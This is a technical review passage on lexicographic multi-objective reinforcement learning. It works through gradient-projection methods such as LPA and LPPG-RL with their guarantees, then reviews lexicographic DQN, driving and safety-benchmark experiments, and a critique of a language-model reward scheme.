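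*Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (Uchibe and Doya, 2009) applies projection to an agent that maximises one average reward while keeping others above thresholds. The method allows only directions that leave every active constraint unchanged, and adds a second step that repairs violated constraints. This projection is stricter than projection onto the half-space, because it also removes any part of the gradient that would improve an active constraint.

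In 20 runs on a problem with three states, three actions and three constraints, the projection method satisfied the constraints early and found the optimal policy. A simpler method, which followed the main reward's gradient only when no constraint was violated, took longer to satisfy them. It also failed to maximise the main reward, because it rarely used that reward's gradient. The projection method does not rank the constraints by importance. When the projected gradient is zero, it may drop a constraint, chosen by its multiplier.

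### Why a finite step can lose ground

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, with returns

$$J_1=-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2),\qquad J_2=x+y$$

The lexicographic optimum is $(0,0)$, the only maximum of $J_1$. At $(1,0)$ the gradients are $g_1=(-1,0)$ and $g_2=(1,1)$, so the half-space projection gives $d=(0,1)$. A step with $\alpha=0.1$ leads to $(1,0.1)$ and lowers $J_1$ from −0.5 to −0.505. This happens because $d$ is tangent to the circle on which $J_1$ is constant, so any step along $d$ ends outside the circle.

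If the agent repeats such steps until the projection is zero, $J_1$ falls by a total of about 0.02 at $\alpha=0.1$ and about 0.002 at $\alpha=0.01$. If objective 1 has a threshold of −0.5, the first step already violates it. Tercan and Prabhu warn that an agent can then switch back and forth between the objectives endlessly.

### The cone and the angle Δ

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) narrows the half-space to a cone. It allows only directions at an angle of at most $90^\circ-\Delta$ to $g_1$, so each step should also improve objective 1 a little. Setting $\Delta=0$ gives the half-space again. If $g_2$ lies outside the cone, at an angle φ to $g_1$, its projection is

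$$d=\frac{\cos\Delta\,\sin(\Delta+\phi)}{\sin\phi}\left(g_2+\frac{\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|}\left(\sin\phi\tan\Delta-\cos\phi\right)g_1\right)$$

At $(1,0)$ the angle φ is 135°. With $\Delta=10^\circ$, the factor in front is 0.799 and the coefficient of $g_1$ is 1.176, so

$$d=0.799\times\big((1,1)+1.176\,(-1,0)\big)=(-0.141,\;0.799)$$

The table compares one step of $\alpha=0.1$ in each direction.

| Direction | New point | $J_1$ (was −0.5) | $J_2$ (was 1) |
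|---|---|---|---|
| $g_2$ alone | (1.1, 0.1) | −0.610 | 1.2 |
| Half-space projection | (1, 0.1) | −0.505 | 1.1 |
| Cone projection, Δ = 10° | (0.986, 0.080) | −0.489 | 1.066 |

A larger $\Delta$ makes the agent stop earlier. With two objectives, LPA finds no acceptable direction once the gradients are more than $180^\circ-2\Delta$ apart. If the agent continues from $(1,0)$ in very small steps with $\Delta=10^\circ$, it stops at about $J_1=-0.43$ and $J_2=1.23$. With $\Delta=2^\circ$, it reaches $J_2=1.38$. The best value of $J_2$ that keeps $J_1$ at $-0.5$ is 1.41.

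At each step, LPA takes the gradient of the first objective that is below its threshold, or of the last objective if all the others meet theirs. It projects this gradient onto the cones of all higher-priority objectives, one after another. LPA can optionally ignore any higher-priority objective that exceeds its threshold by more than a set buffer, so that the agent can use up the surplus.

Tercan and Prabhu tried this rule on two quadratic functions, with $\Delta=2^\circ$ and a threshold of −0.5 on the first. The rule improved the final value of the second function from −0.580 to −0.554 but made the path zigzag. Both runs ended well short of the best value of the second function that meets the threshold on the first, which is about −0.438 according to a separate calculation from the printed functions.

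### What Proposition 5.1 guarantees

Proposition 5.1 in Tercan and Prabhu's paper assumes that every objective is concave and $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. With a small enough step, no objective above the current one decreases. The current one increases unless it is at its maximum or no direction satisfies all the cones. For two objectives, the proof requires a step of at most $1/L$ that also satisfies

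$$\alpha\le\frac{2\sin\Delta\,\|g_1\|}{L\,\sin(\Delta+\phi)\,\|g_2\|}$$

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.43. At $\Delta=0$ it is zero, in line with the loss from the half-space step.

Policy returns are rarely concave in the policy parameters. If a policy takes the better of two actions with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, its return is convex for negative $\theta$. The protection of higher objectives still holds without concavity, because that part of the proof needs only smoothness. The other part uses concavity to ensure that a point with zero gradient is a maximum. The proposition describes single steps and does not show that the policy converges to a lexicographic optimum.

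### LPPG-RL

With three or more objectives, projecting onto one constraint at a time can miss an acceptable direction. Suppose the gradients are $g_1=(0,0,1)$, $g_2=(1,0,-1)$ and $g_3=(-1,1,0)$, and $\Delta=0$. The first projection leaves $g_3$ unchanged. The second turns it into $(-0.5,1,-0.5)$, which would lower objective 1, so LPA finds no acceptable direction. Yet $(0,1,0)$ improves objective 3 and, to first order, changes neither of the others.

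LPPG-RL, which Qiu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, handles all the constraints together. To improve objective $N$, it solves

$$\min_d\|d-g_N\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^\top d\ge-\epsilon_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N$$

The allowances $\epsilon_i$ are zero by default. Qiu and colleagues solve the problem with Dykstra's projection algorithm, which passes over the constraints repeatedly. For each constraint it stores the correction $r_i$ from the previous pass, and adds it back before projecting again:

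$$y=d+r_i,\qquad d\leftarrow\text{projection of }y\text{ onto constraint }i,\qquad r_i\leftarrow y-d$$

In the example, the first three passes give $(-0.5,1,-0.5)$, $(-0.25,1,-0.25)$ and $(-0.125,1,-0.125)$, so the result approaches $(0,1,0)$. Without the stored corrections, repeated projection may end at an allowed direction that is not the closest one. The formula in the main text omits a term, so implementations should follow the pseudocode in the appendix.

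Qiu and colleagues compared the time per search of Dykstra's algorithm with that of three general-purpose solvers. The table gives the average time in milliseconds for Dykstra's algorithm and for OSQP, the fastest of the three solvers. Every task also has two safety objectives.

| Goals | Dykstra | OSQP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 41.5 |
| 20 | 22 | 87 |
| 50 | 686 | 702 |
| 100 | 2,983 | 2,908 |

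The advantage is about twentyfold for one goal, fourfold for 20, and almost gone at 50. With zero allowances, the problem can also be reduced to only $N-1$ unknowns, because the answer always has the form $g_N+\sum_{i<N}\lambda_ig_i$ with non-negative $\lambda_i$. Once the program has the inner products between the gradients, the remaining problem does not depend on the size of the policy network.

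When the projection changes a gradient, it protects the higher objectives, but at least one of them makes no first-order progress. Qiu and colleagues therefore add subproblem exploration, which removes the need for thresholds. At each update the agent draws $N$ at random from 1 to $M$, where $M$ is the number of objectives, and considers only the first $N$. If the resulting direction is zero, it lowers $N$ by one and tries again. The agent therefore trains objective 1 alone in at least $1/M$ of updates.

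### What the two LPPG-RL theorems establish

Theorem 1 concludes that LPPG-RL converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It places the same conditions on the learning rates of the critics and the policy as the Lagrangian method, and assumes that the returns are twice differentiable and smooth with constants $L_i$. It also requires

$$\alpha\le\min_i\frac{2\,g_i^\top d}{L_i\|d\|^2}$$

Unpublished independent checks show two problems with the proof. First, when the allowances are zero and the projection changes the gradient, $d$ is perpendicular to at least one $g_i$, so this limit is zero. In the worked example, $d=(0,1)$ gives $g_1^\top d=0$, so no positive learning rate qualifies. The condition therefore fails exactly when the objectives conflict. Second, the proof uses a lemma about an agent that follows the gradient of a single function, but $d$ is generally not such a gradient.

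A weaker result holds for objective 1. With exact gradients and zero allowances, no update lowers $J_1$ to first order, and at least one in every $M$ updates follows $g_1$ itself. $J_1$ therefore rises by at least $\alpha\|g_1\|^2/M$ per update on average, apart from second-order losses. The squared learning rates have a finite sum, so if the gradients and $J_1$ are bounded, the second-order losses also have a finite sum and $g_1$ must come arbitrarily close to zero. This leads to a stationary point of objective 1, which might be a poor local maximum or a saddle point.

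Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the change in each objective in one update from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$:

$$J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\ge\frac{\alpha\,g_i^\top d}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\gamma\,C_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2}}$$

Here $\eta$ limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. To define $C_i$, average the old policy's advantages over the new policy's actions in each state; $C_i$ is the largest absolute value of this average over all states. If the projection leaves $g_i^\top d = 0$, the first term is zero and the bound allows objective $i$ to get worse. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.0001$ and $C_i=0.01$, the loss can be as large as 1.4. If $g_i^\top d$ is positive, a small enough step improves the objective, because $C_i$ and $\sqrt\eta$ both shrink with the step. The bound is approximate because its derivation drops second-order terms of the same size as the permitted loss.

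### When objective 1 is already at its maximum

At an exact maximum of objective 1, $g_1$ is zero, so every direction $d$ satisfies $g_1^\top d\ge0$ and the projection does not prevent a loss on objective 1. In the two-parameter example, an agent at $(0,0)$ takes the full step along $g_2$. With $\alpha=0.1$ it arrives at $(0.1,0.1)$ and loses 0.01 on objective 1. There the gradients point in opposite directions and the projection is zero, so LPPG-RL follows $g_1$ alone and moves back towards $(0,0)$. The lexicographic optimum is not a fixed point of the algorithm, but with exact gradients the policy still approaches it.

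For two concave objectives, this generalises. Suppose the policy parameters θ approach a limit while both $g_1$ and the projected direction $d=g_2+\lambda g_1$ tend to zero. Let θ′ be any other policy that maximises $J_1$. Concavity gives

$$J_2(\theta')-J_2(\theta)\le g_2^\top(\theta'-\theta)=d^\top(\theta'-\theta)-\lambda\,g_1^\top(\theta'-\theta)\le d^\top(\theta'-\theta)$$

The last step holds because $g_1^\top(\theta'-\theta)\ge J_1(\theta')-J_1(\theta)\ge0$. The right-hand side tends to zero, so θ′ cannot do better on objective 2 than the limit, and the limit is lexicographically optimal. This argument is not in either paper. It holds even if λ grows without bound, as it had to in the earlier example with returns $-\theta^2$ and $\theta$. Without concavity, the limit is guaranteed only to be a stationary point.

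LPA needs a threshold below the maximum of objective 1, because its projection formula divides by $\|g_1\|$. If the threshold is above the maximum, the agent never works on objective 2. If it equals the maximum, gradient ascent may approach it forever without reaching it.

Setting the threshold slightly too low also causes problems. When an $L$-smooth function is δ below its maximum, its gradient has norm at most $\sqrt{2L\delta}$, so the largest safe step shrinks as the threshold approaches the maximum. In the example, with the angles unchanged, moving the threshold from −0.5 to −0.0001 reduces this step from 0.43 to 0.006. Even then, a policy that meets the threshold can score 0.02 on objective 2, while the lexicographic optimum scores 0. LPA can therefore at best solve the thresholded problem, and it solves the strict one only in the limit as the threshold approaches the maximum.

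Two related methods change the step differently. *Text2Data* (2024), a study of data generation from text descriptions, uses a method by Gong and Liu that sets a varying lower limit on progress towards the higher-priority goal. The agent concentrates on that goal until it satisfies the constraint. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) avoids projection and combines all the objectives with a weight that it raises during the search, so the lower objectives can guide the search from the start. A large fixed weight causes known problems, so the method interleaves weight increases with ordinary optimisation steps. The paper analyses the method in terms of constrained stationary points.

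A gradient can also be zero because the batch lacks relevant experience. In Qiu and colleagues' navigation task, the obstacle penalty is non-zero only inside the obstacle. If no trajectory in a batch enters it, every observed penalty is zero and the estimated gradient contains only critic error. The projection does not protect this objective until some trajectories have entered the obstacle.

### Noisy gradients

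Agents estimate gradients from samples, so the estimates are noisy, and Tercan and Prabhu note that their algorithm may be sensitive to this noise. Qiu and colleagues write that noise and finite samples bias the search, so in practice it typically settles at a local stationary point. Three small unpublished calculations, made as independent checks, show how noise can change the answer.

The first applies LPPG-RL to the two-parameter example. Suppose $g_2$ is exact, while the estimate of $g_1$ is off by $(0.1,0.1)$ or $(-0.1,-0.1)$ with equal probability. At a point $(s,s)$ with $0 < s < 0.1$, the estimate points the wrong way half the time. When it does, it doesn't conflict with $g_2$, so the agent takes the full step along $g_2$, which is more than ten times as long as the true $g_1$. The steps back are too short to compensate, so however small the learning rate becomes, the policy settles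 near $(0.1,0.1)$, where it loses 0.01 on objective 1.

Ordinary gradient ascent averages out such noise, whether it follows a single objective or a weighted sum with fixed weights. Projection does not, because the projected direction is a nonlinear function of the gradient estimates and can be biased even when the estimates are unbiased. Larger batches help by reducing the noise. In this example, halving the noise halves the distance from the optimum.

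An error can also create a false conflict between objectives. In the previous section's example, the critic's estimate for a is 10.001 instead of 10. If a policy chooses a and b equally often and never takes c, the estimated $g_1$ for the two actions is $(0.00025,-0.00025)$, and $g_2$ is $(-1.25,1.25)$. These gradients point in opposite directions, so the projection of $g_2$ is zero and the agent learns a instead of b. This happens however small $g_1$ is, because the half-space depends only on its direction.

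An allowance of $\epsilon_1=0.001$ would remove this false conflict, since $g_1^\top g_2$ is only −0.0006. But the allowance limits the loss per unit of learning rate, not the total loss in return. With exact gradients and the same allowance, a policy that starts near b and chooses between b and c drifts until it takes c about a third of the time. Updates for objective 2 push towards c and updates for objective 1 push back, and these balance only when $\|g_1\|^2=\epsilon_1$. The policy then loses about 0.03 on objective 1, over thirty times the allowance.

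LPA's cone gives some protection against errors in direction. If the estimated $g_1$ is off by an angle of at most Δ, no direction inside the cone reduces objective 1 to first order. However, if the noise is perpendicular to the true gradient and ten times as long, the estimate is off by 84°. A Δ that large leaves only directions within 6° of the estimate. Near the maximum of objective 1, the true gradient shrinks but the noise may not, so no fixed Δ is enough.

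### Maze and fruit-tree experiments

Tercan and Prabhu combined LPA with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that uses the returns of complete episodes and no critic. In their first maze, objective 1 was mainly to avoid penalty tiles and objective 2 was to finish quickly. Seven of ten random seeds produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90 of 100 test episodes.

In the second maze, objective 1 was to reach the goal and objective 2 was to avoid penalties, the combination on which thresholded Q-learning fails. Four of ten seeds reached 90% after 4,000 training episodes. The method can therefore find such policies, but these results do not show that it does so reliably.

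The fruit-tree task has five left-or-right decisions leading to 32 fruits, each with values for six nutrients. The agent must find the fruit that best fits the thresholds and the order. In results averaged over three seeds, thresholded Q-learning and half-space projection failed to find it, while cone projection succeeded with a suitable Δ but was sensitive to that choice. These results favor cone projection over half-space projection, but three seeds are few, given that cone projection failed on six of ten seeds in one maze.

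### Navigation experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-RL with PPO on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goals. The objectives, in order of priority, were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, and reach one goal or two. The table lists the return on each objective, in that order, after a million steps, averaged over ten seeds.

| Method | One goal | Two goals | Two goals, reversed |
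|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100, −19, 714 | 98, 0, 631, 246 | 97, 0, 603, −39 |
| Lexicographic PPO | 100, −20, 740 | 100, −10, 753, 382 | 100, −10, 785, 197 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100, −12, 704 | 98, 0, 199, 604 | 98, 0, 258, 612 |
| LPPG-RL | 98, 0, 427 | 96, 0, 587, 459 | 97, 0, 591, 426 |

By Qiu and colleagues' criteria, only the full LPPG-RL completed every objective in all three tests. Lexicographic PPO entered the obstacle in every test, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the multiplier settings. With two goals, LPA reached the first but did not reliably reach the second, which they attribute to the difficulty of choosing thresholds without prior knowledge.

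Without subproblem exploration, the agent favored the lower-priority goal over the higher-priority one. Qiu and colleagues explain that early trajectories covered few states, which biased the advantage estimates and made forbidden directions look acceptable. The agent then collected most of its experience near the lower-priority goal, which reinforced the bias.

A strict comparison of the averages gives a different ranking, because a strict order ignores everything else once objective 1 differs. LPPG-RL scored below lexicographic PPO on objective 1 in every test, so lexicographic PPO would rank first in both two-goal tests, despite entering the obstacle. LPA would also rank above LPPG-RL with two goals in the original order. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to exploration noise, and the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. Their criterion of completed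 objectives is reasonable for this task, but it works like a set of thresholds.

The same issue arises in their test on a simulated humanoid robot, which had to stay upright, then move forward, then use little effort. Over five seeds, LPPG-RL scored 108 for forward movement, against 62 for ordinary PPO with the default reward weights, and it used less effort (16 against 27). But ordinary PPO did better on staying upright, the first objective, averaging 571 against 543 for LPPG-RL. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to subproblem exploration, which gives only part of the training to the highest-priority objective.

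## Using neural networks: what the guarantees lose and what experiments found

A table needs one entry for every state-action pair, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or the positions and speeds of thirty cars. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs one estimated Q-value per action. All states share the network's weights, so the network gives estimates even for states the agent has never visited. Skalse and colleagues call it straightforward to combine their value-based algorithm with such a network. The combination is easy to program, but their convergence theorem applies only when the Q-values are stored in a table.

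### Where the tabular proof breaks

The proof begins with a lemma in which each update moves one table entry towards its target and leaves the others unchanged. In a network, one update changes the estimates for many states, including the state that supplied the target. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and estimates the values of two states as $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so both true values are 0. The agent moves from the first state to the second and updates only the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is $1.8w$, and with a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. The error therefore grows without limit. Li and Czarnecki point out that a DQN is not guaranteed to converge to the true Q-values, and they found the learned values very inaccurate in practice.

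Even when training is stable, some error usually remains, and then the next step of the proof fails, because it requires the filter to be right in every state after some point in time. In the three-action example with τ = 0.05, this requires errors below 0.025. A network whose errors settle at 0.04 may drop b or keep c forever. The targets for objective 2 in earlier states are then permanently wrong, by up to 4.5 if b is missing and 40.5 if c is present. In the tabular proof, this disturbance had to vanish before objective 2 could converge. The regret bound for approximately linear models had a similar term, a loss per episode that more data does not remove.

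The remaining errors also differ between states, because a network tends to be most accurate where it has the most data. The table applies the earlier condition, $2e\le\tau<g-2e$, to two states of a driving task.

| State | Largest error | Gap | Tolerances certain to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 to just under 0.03 |
| Busy junction | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 to just under 0.8 |

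No single τ lies in both ranges. A table avoids this conflict because its errors shrink to zero everywhere, so any τ below the smallest gap eventually works.

A neural network also almost never gives two actions exactly equal estimates, because it computes them from different weights. In a table that starts at zero, an action's estimated cost stays at exactly zero if no collision ever follows it, so equally safe actions tie exactly. The proof requires the estimates of tied actions to come within τ of each other and stay there, so τ must stay above the network's error. A tolerance that shrinks to zero can work for a table, but in a network it eventually breaks every tie.

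False ties become more likely as the number of actions grows. Suppose the estimate for the best action is exact, and ten other actions are each worse by 0.5 on objective 1. Their estimation errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. At τ = 0.1, each of the ten has about a 2% chance of passing the filter, but the chance that at least one passes is about 21%. If one does and objective 2 favours the bad actions, the agent takes an action whose safety the network has overestimated.

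With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the filter cannot check each action in turn. The gap that the proof relies on may also not exist, because only a finite set of actions is sure to have a smallest non-zero difference in value. In the earlier example with rewards of $-\theta^2$ and $\theta$, any positive tolerance lets the agent choose a $\theta$ above the optimum of 0.

Rietz and colleagues designed prioritised soft Q-decomposition, published in 2024, for continuous actions. It builds on soft Q-learning, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its Q-value. The method adds a term to the lower-priority Q-value that is zero for actions within a tolerance of the best on every higher objective and minus infinity for all others, so forbidden actions have probability zero. An agent can combine Q-functions that were trained separately, then adapt the lower-priority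 one using stored data. As the planning example with working and resting illustrated, this adaptation is necessary because the values in a Q-function trained alone depend on later actions that the filter will forbid. Rietz and colleagues report successful results on simulated robots. However, the permitted set depends on learned estimates, so errors in the higher-priority Q-function still admit or exclude the wrong actions.

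### The lexicographic deep Q-network

Skalse and colleagues call their neural-network version the lexicographic deep Q-network (LDQN). It stores up to 100,000 past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of them. For each sampled step, it filters the actions and computes the targets as in the tabular algorithm, then adjusts the weights to bring the estimates closer to those targets. It filters again whenever a step is resampled, so an old step gets a better target once the filters have improved.

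LDQN explores on 5% of steps throughout training, while the convergence theorem requires exploration to decrease toward zero. Even the tabular agents in the paper use a fixed learning rate of 0.01, which the theorem excludes. The experiments therefore do not test the theorem, though they do show how practical versions of the algorithms behave.

The tolerance in LDQN is a fixed proportion σ of the best estimate, so, as described earlier, it shrinks to zero when perfect safety is attainable. Suppose three actions are equally safe, and the network estimates their values on the safety objective as −0.004, −0.001 and −0.003. At σ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.00005, which rules out every action but the second. The reward should decide between the three but has no influence. A builder can measure how much the estimates differ among actions known to be equally safe and set a minimum tolerance above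 that spread, which is 0.003 in this example.

The rule also needs the absolute value of the best estimate, as explained earlier, or no action passes when values are negative. Li and Czarnecki's filter always keeps the action with the highest estimate, so its set is never empty. This prevents a crash, but it can also hide a sign error, because the program would keep running as if the tolerance were zero.

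### Driving with separate networks

Li and Czarnecki trained their agent in a traffic simulator with nine actions for speed and lane changes. In order of priority, the agent had to rule out impossible lane changes, avoid collisions, obey the rules on yielding and turning lanes, and drive fast without extreme manoeuvres. Networks learned the collision and traffic-rule objectives, and fixed rules handled the other two. Learned and fixed objectives can be combined because each objective passes only a set of acceptable actions to the next. A fixed rule at the top adds no estimation error.

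Thresholded Q-learning caps values at a fixed level, but noise makes its targets too low. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the next outcome is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average of 5 meets the threshold, but capping each sample first gives 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Errors in the network cause a similar bias. For a safety objective with a collision penalty of 1 and a threshold of $t$ between −1 and 0, the target becomes wrong if the network underestimates the next state's value by more than $(1-1/\gamma)\,t$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $t=-0.5$, this margin is about 0.005.

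They therefore learned uncapped Q-values and accepted any action within 0.2 of the best during training. For safety, they then tuned this tolerance by hand before testing. A tolerance of 0.2 is large relative to the collision penalty of 1, because at any discount factor above 0.8 the bound on the total loss, $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, exceeds that penalty.

The agent also explores in order of priority. At each step, the program can select one objective to explore. The agent then takes a random action from those that passed the filters for all higher-priority objectives. When it explores traffic rules, for example, it tries only actions that the safety network accepts.

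After training, Li and Czarnecki tested three agents on 1,000 random episodes each. The table gives the rate of each kind of violation.

| Agent | Collision | Failure to yield | Wrong turning lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DQN with a weighted sum of rewards | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ordered objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordered objectives, one safety estimate per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

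The last agent estimates the risk from each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles and uses the worst estimate for each action. It collided in 3.5% of episodes on a ring road that it had not been trained on.

Replacing the weighted sum with ordered objectives cut collisions by a factor of three, and the better safety network cut them by a factor of three again. The accuracy of the safety estimates therefore mattered about as much as the order. The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the ordered agent also has separate networks and a hand-written rule for comfort. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the single DQN without much improvement, but they acknowledge that a good set may exist.

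### Thresholds that the user can change, and norms

*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) trains one DQN for a range of thresholds, so the user can change them without retraining. It solves the thresholded problem, not the strict one. Citing Vamplew and colleagues, Dornheim limits the underlying method to episodic tasks in which thresholded rewards arrive only at the end. In such tasks the agent has received none of the thresholded reward when it makes a decision, so the state does not need to record a running total.

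Alcaraz's agent gets its first objective from a program that determines whether the agent has broken a norm. The program combines the arguments of several parties, such as a taxi company and the police. For example, taxis are exempt from a ban on stopping on the road, but not if there is parking nearby. Each violation gives a reward of −1 on the first objective, and the agent learns separate Q-values for violations and for its ordinary task. Alcaraz rejects using a single reward with a penalty for violations, because a large enough task reward could outweigh the penalty.

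The agent learned to avoid violations on a 10 × 10 grid, where a program can check the facts exactly. For images or text, Alcaraz suggests using a classifier or a language model to extract the facts. This adds a source of error that the tolerance cannot correct. If the classifier misses one kind of violation, the agent receives the wrong reward on objective 1, and estimating the Q-values more accurately does not correct that error.

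Discounting can also make later violations look acceptable. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 60 steps ahead counts as only 0.55 of an immediate one, so a tolerance that excludes an immediate violation can still allow the later one. For tasks that end, Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 on the violation objective.

### Three safety benchmarks

Skalse and colleagues compared LDQN, lexicographic A2C and lexicographic PPO with three constrained methods. RCPO maximises reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. AproPO keeps both reward and cost within chosen ranges. VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a set level. The lexicographic agents had to minimise cost first and maximise reward second. Each method ran ten times on each task.

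| Task | Cost | Reward | RCPO's limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart | leaving a safe region | keeping the pole high | 10 |
| GridNav: cross a grid | entering unsafe squares | reaching the goal quickly | 5 |
| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | 1 per collision | 10 for arriving | 1 |

The methods therefore had different goals. In Intersection, an agent that crashes exactly once per trip meets RCPO's limit.

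In CartSafe, all methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary DQN and A2C, while lexicographic A2C and PPO earned the least. However, LDQN sometimes left the safe region, although Skalse and colleagues note that a policy can earn a high reward without leaving it. Strict ordering does not allow safety to be traded for reward, so lexicographic A2C and PPO, which were good at staying inside the region, followed the order more closely than LDQN did. LDQN's tolerance of σ = 0.001 is too small to permit much extra cost, so network error and random exploration are more likely explanations for its violations.

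GridNav gave the opposite result. LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. Lexicographic A2C and PPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC. AproPO did badly on both reward and safety.

Staying near the start may be the correct behaviour here. At each step, the environment moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.1. If one of the four directions leads to an unsafe square, that step carries a 2.5% risk, and ten such steps give an expected 0.25 unsafe entries. If the agent can wait somewhere with a lower risk, strict ordering requires it to wait, whatever the reward at the goal. But the agent could behave in much the same way because the tolerance has collapsed. Far from the unsafe squares, the best cost is close to zero, which can make the tolerance so small that network errors decide every move and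 the reward has no influence. Exact planning could distinguish these explanations, because the grid is finite. In either case, LDQN's lower cost suggests that lexicographic A2C and PPO had not minimised objective 1 when they headed for the goal.

In Intersection, every method had about as many collisions as a random agent. The methods' rewards still rose, and lexicographic A2C and RCPO had the highest rewards among the safety methods. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the first objective is too difficult, their algorithms "fail gracefully" by optimising the second.

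The same result could also mean that the agents did not enforce the priority. Pursuing the reward is correct if no policy could reduce collisions, because all policies then tie on objective 1. But if a safer policy existed, the agents pursued the reward while objective 1 remained unsolved. The comparison does not establish what collision rate is attainable. Li and Czarnecki's results suggest that learned policies can reduce collisions at junctions, but they used a different simulator and also penalised their agent when a collision was less than three seconds away and getting closer. That penalty gives the network far more to learn from than collisions alone.

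The filter treats actions as equally safe when the network gives them the same estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose waiting leads to a collision 10% of the time and driving on leads to one 50% of the time, but the network estimates −0.4 for both. Both actions pass the filter, and the agent drives on because that earns the reward for arriving. A designer who puts safety first would do better to have the agent fall back on a cautious default until the safety network has been shown to predict collisions.

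Even with accurate estimates, the tolerance in Intersection permits some loss. If the best value on the cost objective is −0.5, σ = 0.05 gives a tolerance of 0.025. Over ten such decisions, the agent could add as many as 0.25 expected collisions. Qiu and colleagues later tested lexicographic PPO on a different task, navigation, so their tests do not replicate these results.

### The tolerance sweep and the number of objectives

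In the CartSafe test mentioned earlier, Skalse and colleagues ran LDQN with tolerances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and performance changed fairly gradually. This is encouraging for a builder who cannot measure the gap, but the steps are coarse. In the main CartSafe experiment, the tolerance was 0.001 times the best value, so it would reach 0.2 only if that value were −200. The main experiment's tolerance therefore probably lay between 0 and 0.2, a range in which the sweep included no values. Gradual change in one task is also weak evidence about tasks where a small increase in τ allows a disastrous action.

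In another experiment, Skalse and colleagues measured how learning time depends on the number of objectives. They generated random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, 30 for each trial, and counted the episodes until an agent's average reward settled. The tabular agents used Q-learning, Expected SARSA and Double Q-learning, and the others were lexicographic A2C and PPO. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives, which the researchers take as a sign that the methods can handle many objectives.

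Random problems are an easy test of this. If the rewards come from a continuous range, exact ties have probability zero, and objective 1 alone determines the optimal policy. The 1% tolerance used in these tests can make some actions count as tied, but each further filter leaves fewer choices for the objectives below it. The test also measures only when rewards stabilize, so an agent that settles early on the wrong policy scores well. A harder test would include many true ties at each level, so that every added objective changes the optimal policy.

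### A language-model reward that is not lexicographic

*EvoIdeator* (2026) applies the term "lexicographic" to a reward for training a language model to write research proposals. Another language model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks, and method. Four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation and length. If $P$ is the number of primary criteria met and $S$ the number of secondary ones, the reward is

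$$r=\begin{cases}P&\text{if }P\ge4\\P+S&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*EvoIdeator* claims that this scheme "strictly prioritizes scientific rigor", but the formula does not encode a strict order, as direct calculation shows.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

The highest possible reward, 7, goes to a proposal that fails two primary criteria. Meeting one more of them lowers its reward to 4. Once a proposal meets four primary criteria, the secondary ones no longer count, even to break ties. Training compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above their average, so it can favour an attempt that scores 7 over a perfect one that scores 5.

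A reward of $5P+S$ would rank individual proposals correctly, because one more primary criterion adds 5 and all the secondary criteria together add at most 4. But it would not always rank policies in strict order by their averages, because the average number of primary criteria met can differ by an arbitrarily small amount instead of by at least 1. For example, a policy that averages 4 primary criteria and no secondary ones scores 20, while one that averages 3.9 primary and 4 secondary criteria scores 23.5.

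In *EvoIdeator*'s tests, first drafts from the trained model met only about 1.5 primary criteria on average, so at least 63% of them must have met fewer than four. In that range, the formula gives all nine criteria equal weight. After one round of feedback, the average was about 3.2, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model with the same kind of feedback. Training improved the primary scores, but training on an ordinary sum of all nine criteria could have had the same effect.

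*EvoIdeator* presents the trained model's weaker results on innovation and length as the expected effect of the priority. But after feedback, the trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained model on innovation (0.47 against 0.41), and only the length score fell, from 0.33 to 0.18. This drop is weak evidence that the model learned an order, because more detailed proposals may be longer anyway.

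## Checking whether a trained policy respects the order

The neural-network experiments often left it unclear whether an agent had put objective 1 first, because they did not establish the best performance possible on that objective. A builder can check this by training a second agent on objective 1 alone, comparing the two agents on that objective, repeating the training at several tolerances, and solving a small version of the task exactly.

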